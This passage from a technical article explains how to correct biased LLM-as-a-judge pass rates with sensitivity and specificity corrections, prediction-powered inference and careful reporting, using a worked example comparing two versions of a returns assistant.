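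Sharing is safe if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is good, and not on which system wrote it. A judge that favours its own family breaks that rule, but so can an unrelated judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points:

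| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Shared error rates made Gemma look far worse than Qwen, and the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero for both judges. A developer would have chosen Qwen, the weaker model, with great confidence. Separate error rates avoided that false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to show which model was better, running from about −64 to +53 points for one judge and from about −64 to +35 for the other.

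Fiedler recommends checking the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on each system before comparing systems. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear warning against using shared error rates. In mathematics, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and chance could explain the difference. But shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them.

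### The margin of error

Lee and colleagues' interval allows for chance in both the raw pass rate and the error rates. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[raw × (1 − raw) ÷ n + (1 − true)² × spec × (1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + true² × sens × (1 − sens) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

n is the number of replies that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of replies that humans labelled bad and good. Grading more replies with the judge reduces only the first term. For the GPT version, with n = 2,000, m₀ = 120 and m₁ = 280, the 95% margin is ±6.6 points.

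If the shop ignored the judge and used only the 400 human labels, the margin would be 4.5 points, so using the judge has made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where the corrected estimates from all seven judges they tested were less precise than estimates from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for this correction to improve on human labels alone.

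In one of their examples, about 200 labels bring the interval below 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. Narrowing the GPT version's interval to 10 points would take roughly 530 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

The balance between good and bad labelled replies also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each in a pilot, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. But the shop can't find extra bad replies by picking ones the judge marked as failing, because that would make the judge's specificity look higher than it is.

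### Prediction-powered inference

The shop can get a more precise estimate from the same labels with prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a small set of measurements with many machine predictions. For the GPT version, it works as follows:

1. The judge grades the replies to the 2,000 messages that nobody labelled and passes 78.5%.
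2. On the 400 labelled messages, the judge passes 78.5% of replies and people pass 70%, so the judge is 8.5 points too generous.
3. The shop subtracts this excess: 78.5% − 8.5% = 70%.

If the judge had passed only 76.5% of the unlabelled replies, the estimate would be 68%. The lower rate would suggest that the labelled sample was slightly easier than the rest, which the shop couldn't learn from the labels alone. The method doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so it also works with numerical scores. The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is, provided the labelled replies are a random sample of those being evaluated.

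An inaccurate judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

At λ = 0 the shop uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it uses the original method. Software chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance, and this λ falls towards 0 as the judge gets worse. For the GPT version, the best λ is 0.57, so a judge's rate of 76.5% on the unlabelled replies would give an estimate of 68.9%.

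Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods mathematically and in simulations. Their formulas give the following 95% margins for the shop, in points either way:

| Method | GPT version | Claude version |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2 | 3.6 |
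| With the best weight | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples. They also show that with pass-or-fail verdicts, the weighted version is as precise as these data allow. The older correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the fact that people marked 70% of a random sample as good.

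The older correction, the sensitivity and specificity formula, has an advantage when the labels come from different replies than the ones being scored. Suppose the shop had labelled only replies from an earlier GPT version that was good half the time, and the judge had the same error rates then. The judge would have passed 67.5% of those replies, 17.5 points too many. Subtracting 17.5 points from the new version's 78.5% would give 61%, while the formula would still give 70%. If the shop can label a fresh sample from each version, it should use prediction-powered inference. If it has only old labels, it can use the formula, but it has to assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

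To compare the two versions, the shop should apply the method to the difference between the two replies to each message. Fiedler recommends calculating the interval with the bootstrap. A program draws 400 labelled messages with replacement, keeping both replies to a message together, and does the same with the unlabelled messages. It then recalculates the difference, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the shop, the difference is zero, with a margin of about 4 points if the judge's mistakes on good replies are independent.

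These corrections can't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted method correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used the method to measure how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have given on their own. Judging 3,000 searches worked nearly as well as judging 60,000, so the number of human labels soon limited the precision of the estimate.

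Divekar also ranked three versions of a live search system using 8,400 model judgements and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate the versions. The version that the corrected scores ranked first raised daily sales by about 4% in a live experiment. This is encouraging, but a random guess would have picked the best of three versions a third of the time.

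### How far a judge can stretch the labels

Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that any such method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and people's labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label does the work of at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the shop's example, that is 1.6 for the GPT version and 2.5 for the Claude version. So the judge's leniency towards its own family has a cost even after the correction, because the shop needs more human labels to evaluate the GPT version equally well.

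If the judge agrees with people no more often than the system gives good outputs, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the labels. This limit doesn't apply to the shop now, since both agreement rates are above 70%. But if both versions improved to 95% good replies and the judge's error rates stayed the same, agreement would be 93.3% and 94.3%. Each label used with the judge would then be equivalent to only 1.25 labels without it for the GPT version and 1.5 for the Claude version. With so few bad replies left, most of the replies the judge failed would be good.

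In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is mathematical, so it applies to current judges as well as the older ones tested, and to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

A judge can save more human labels when grading is easier than the task itself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make the human labels worth up to four times as many. A judge with a checked answer key has a good chance of doing this. The limit also assumes that the shop labels replies at random and treats all verdicts alike.

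Two newer methods accept some bias to try to get more accurate estimates from very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. If the judge had passed 4 of 10 labelled bad replies, for example, the method would allow false pass rates of roughly 25% to 60%. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

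*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a way to choose which outputs people should label. The method draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. It needed 32.5% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same accuracy. However, it estimates how well the judge's scores correlate with people's, not the judge's false pass rate, so the shop can't use it for the corrections above.

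### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. When two labellers disagree, the shop should first check the policy to see whether one of them made a mistake, such as counting the 30 days from delivery. If both labellers make the same mistake, none of these corrections will remove it.

Other disagreements arise because a reply or criterion is ambiguous. Suppose people could reasonably mark 24 of the GPT version's 400 replies either way, and the shop has counted 12 of them as good. The version's true rate is then anywhere from 67% to 73%, depending on how the shop interprets those 24 replies. Collecting more labels won't narrow that range. The shop has to clarify its criterion or report both figures.

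Forcing a choice can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the labellers and the judge would both rate 20 replies as borderline. If they must pass or fail each one, and the labellers pass 15 while the judge passes 5, the shop counts at least 10 errors even though their ratings would have matched. The "maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues suggest would avoid this. They warn that forced choices can also undermine prediction-powered inference, because it corrects the judge towards whichever answers people happened to choose.

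With several labellers, the shop must also decide how many objections should fail a reply. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as a policy decision. The shop could reasonably fail a reply that might promise money if one labeller in three objects, but it should set that rule before it sees how each version scores.

### What to report

Readers of the shop's results need to know which models wrote the replies, questions, answer keys and verdicts, and how those models are related. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, is a good example of such disclosure. It reports that every agent and judge came from one model family, and that experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, while a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Readers can therefore see that much of the reported agreement is between models.

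Ravikumar similarly discloses that the judge shares a vendor with one of the four systems, and that the labelling form displayed the judge's verdicts. Relabelling 59 items with the verdicts hidden gave the same answer 94.9% of the time. But the form also offered different catalogue entries the second time, so the agreement doesn't show how much the verdicts influenced the original labels.

Fiedler's checklist also includes the correction method, whether systems share calibration labels, and each system's error rates with intervals. The report should also explain what the intervals cover, since an interval based only on the number of test messages leaves out uncertainty about the judge. If the error rates are poor or differ a lot between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

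For the two versions of the returns assistant, the report could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | One version on GPT and one on Claude, with the same prompt and policy |
| Questions | 2,400 real customer messages; no model wrote or edited them |
| Judge | A GPT model, related to the GPT version; prompt tuned on separate replies |
| Human labels | 400 replies per version, from a random sample; labellers saw neither the version nor the verdict |
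| Sensitivity | 95% for both versions (92% to 98%) |
| False pass rate | GPT version 40% (31% to 49%); Claude version 20% (13% to 27%) |
| Raw pass rate | GPT version 78.5%; Claude version 72.5% |
| Corrected pass rate | GPT version 70% (66% to 74%); Claude version 70% (67% to 73%) |
| Difference | 0 points (−4 to +4) |
| Method | Weighted prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each version; 95% intervals cover the choice of messages and the judge's errors |
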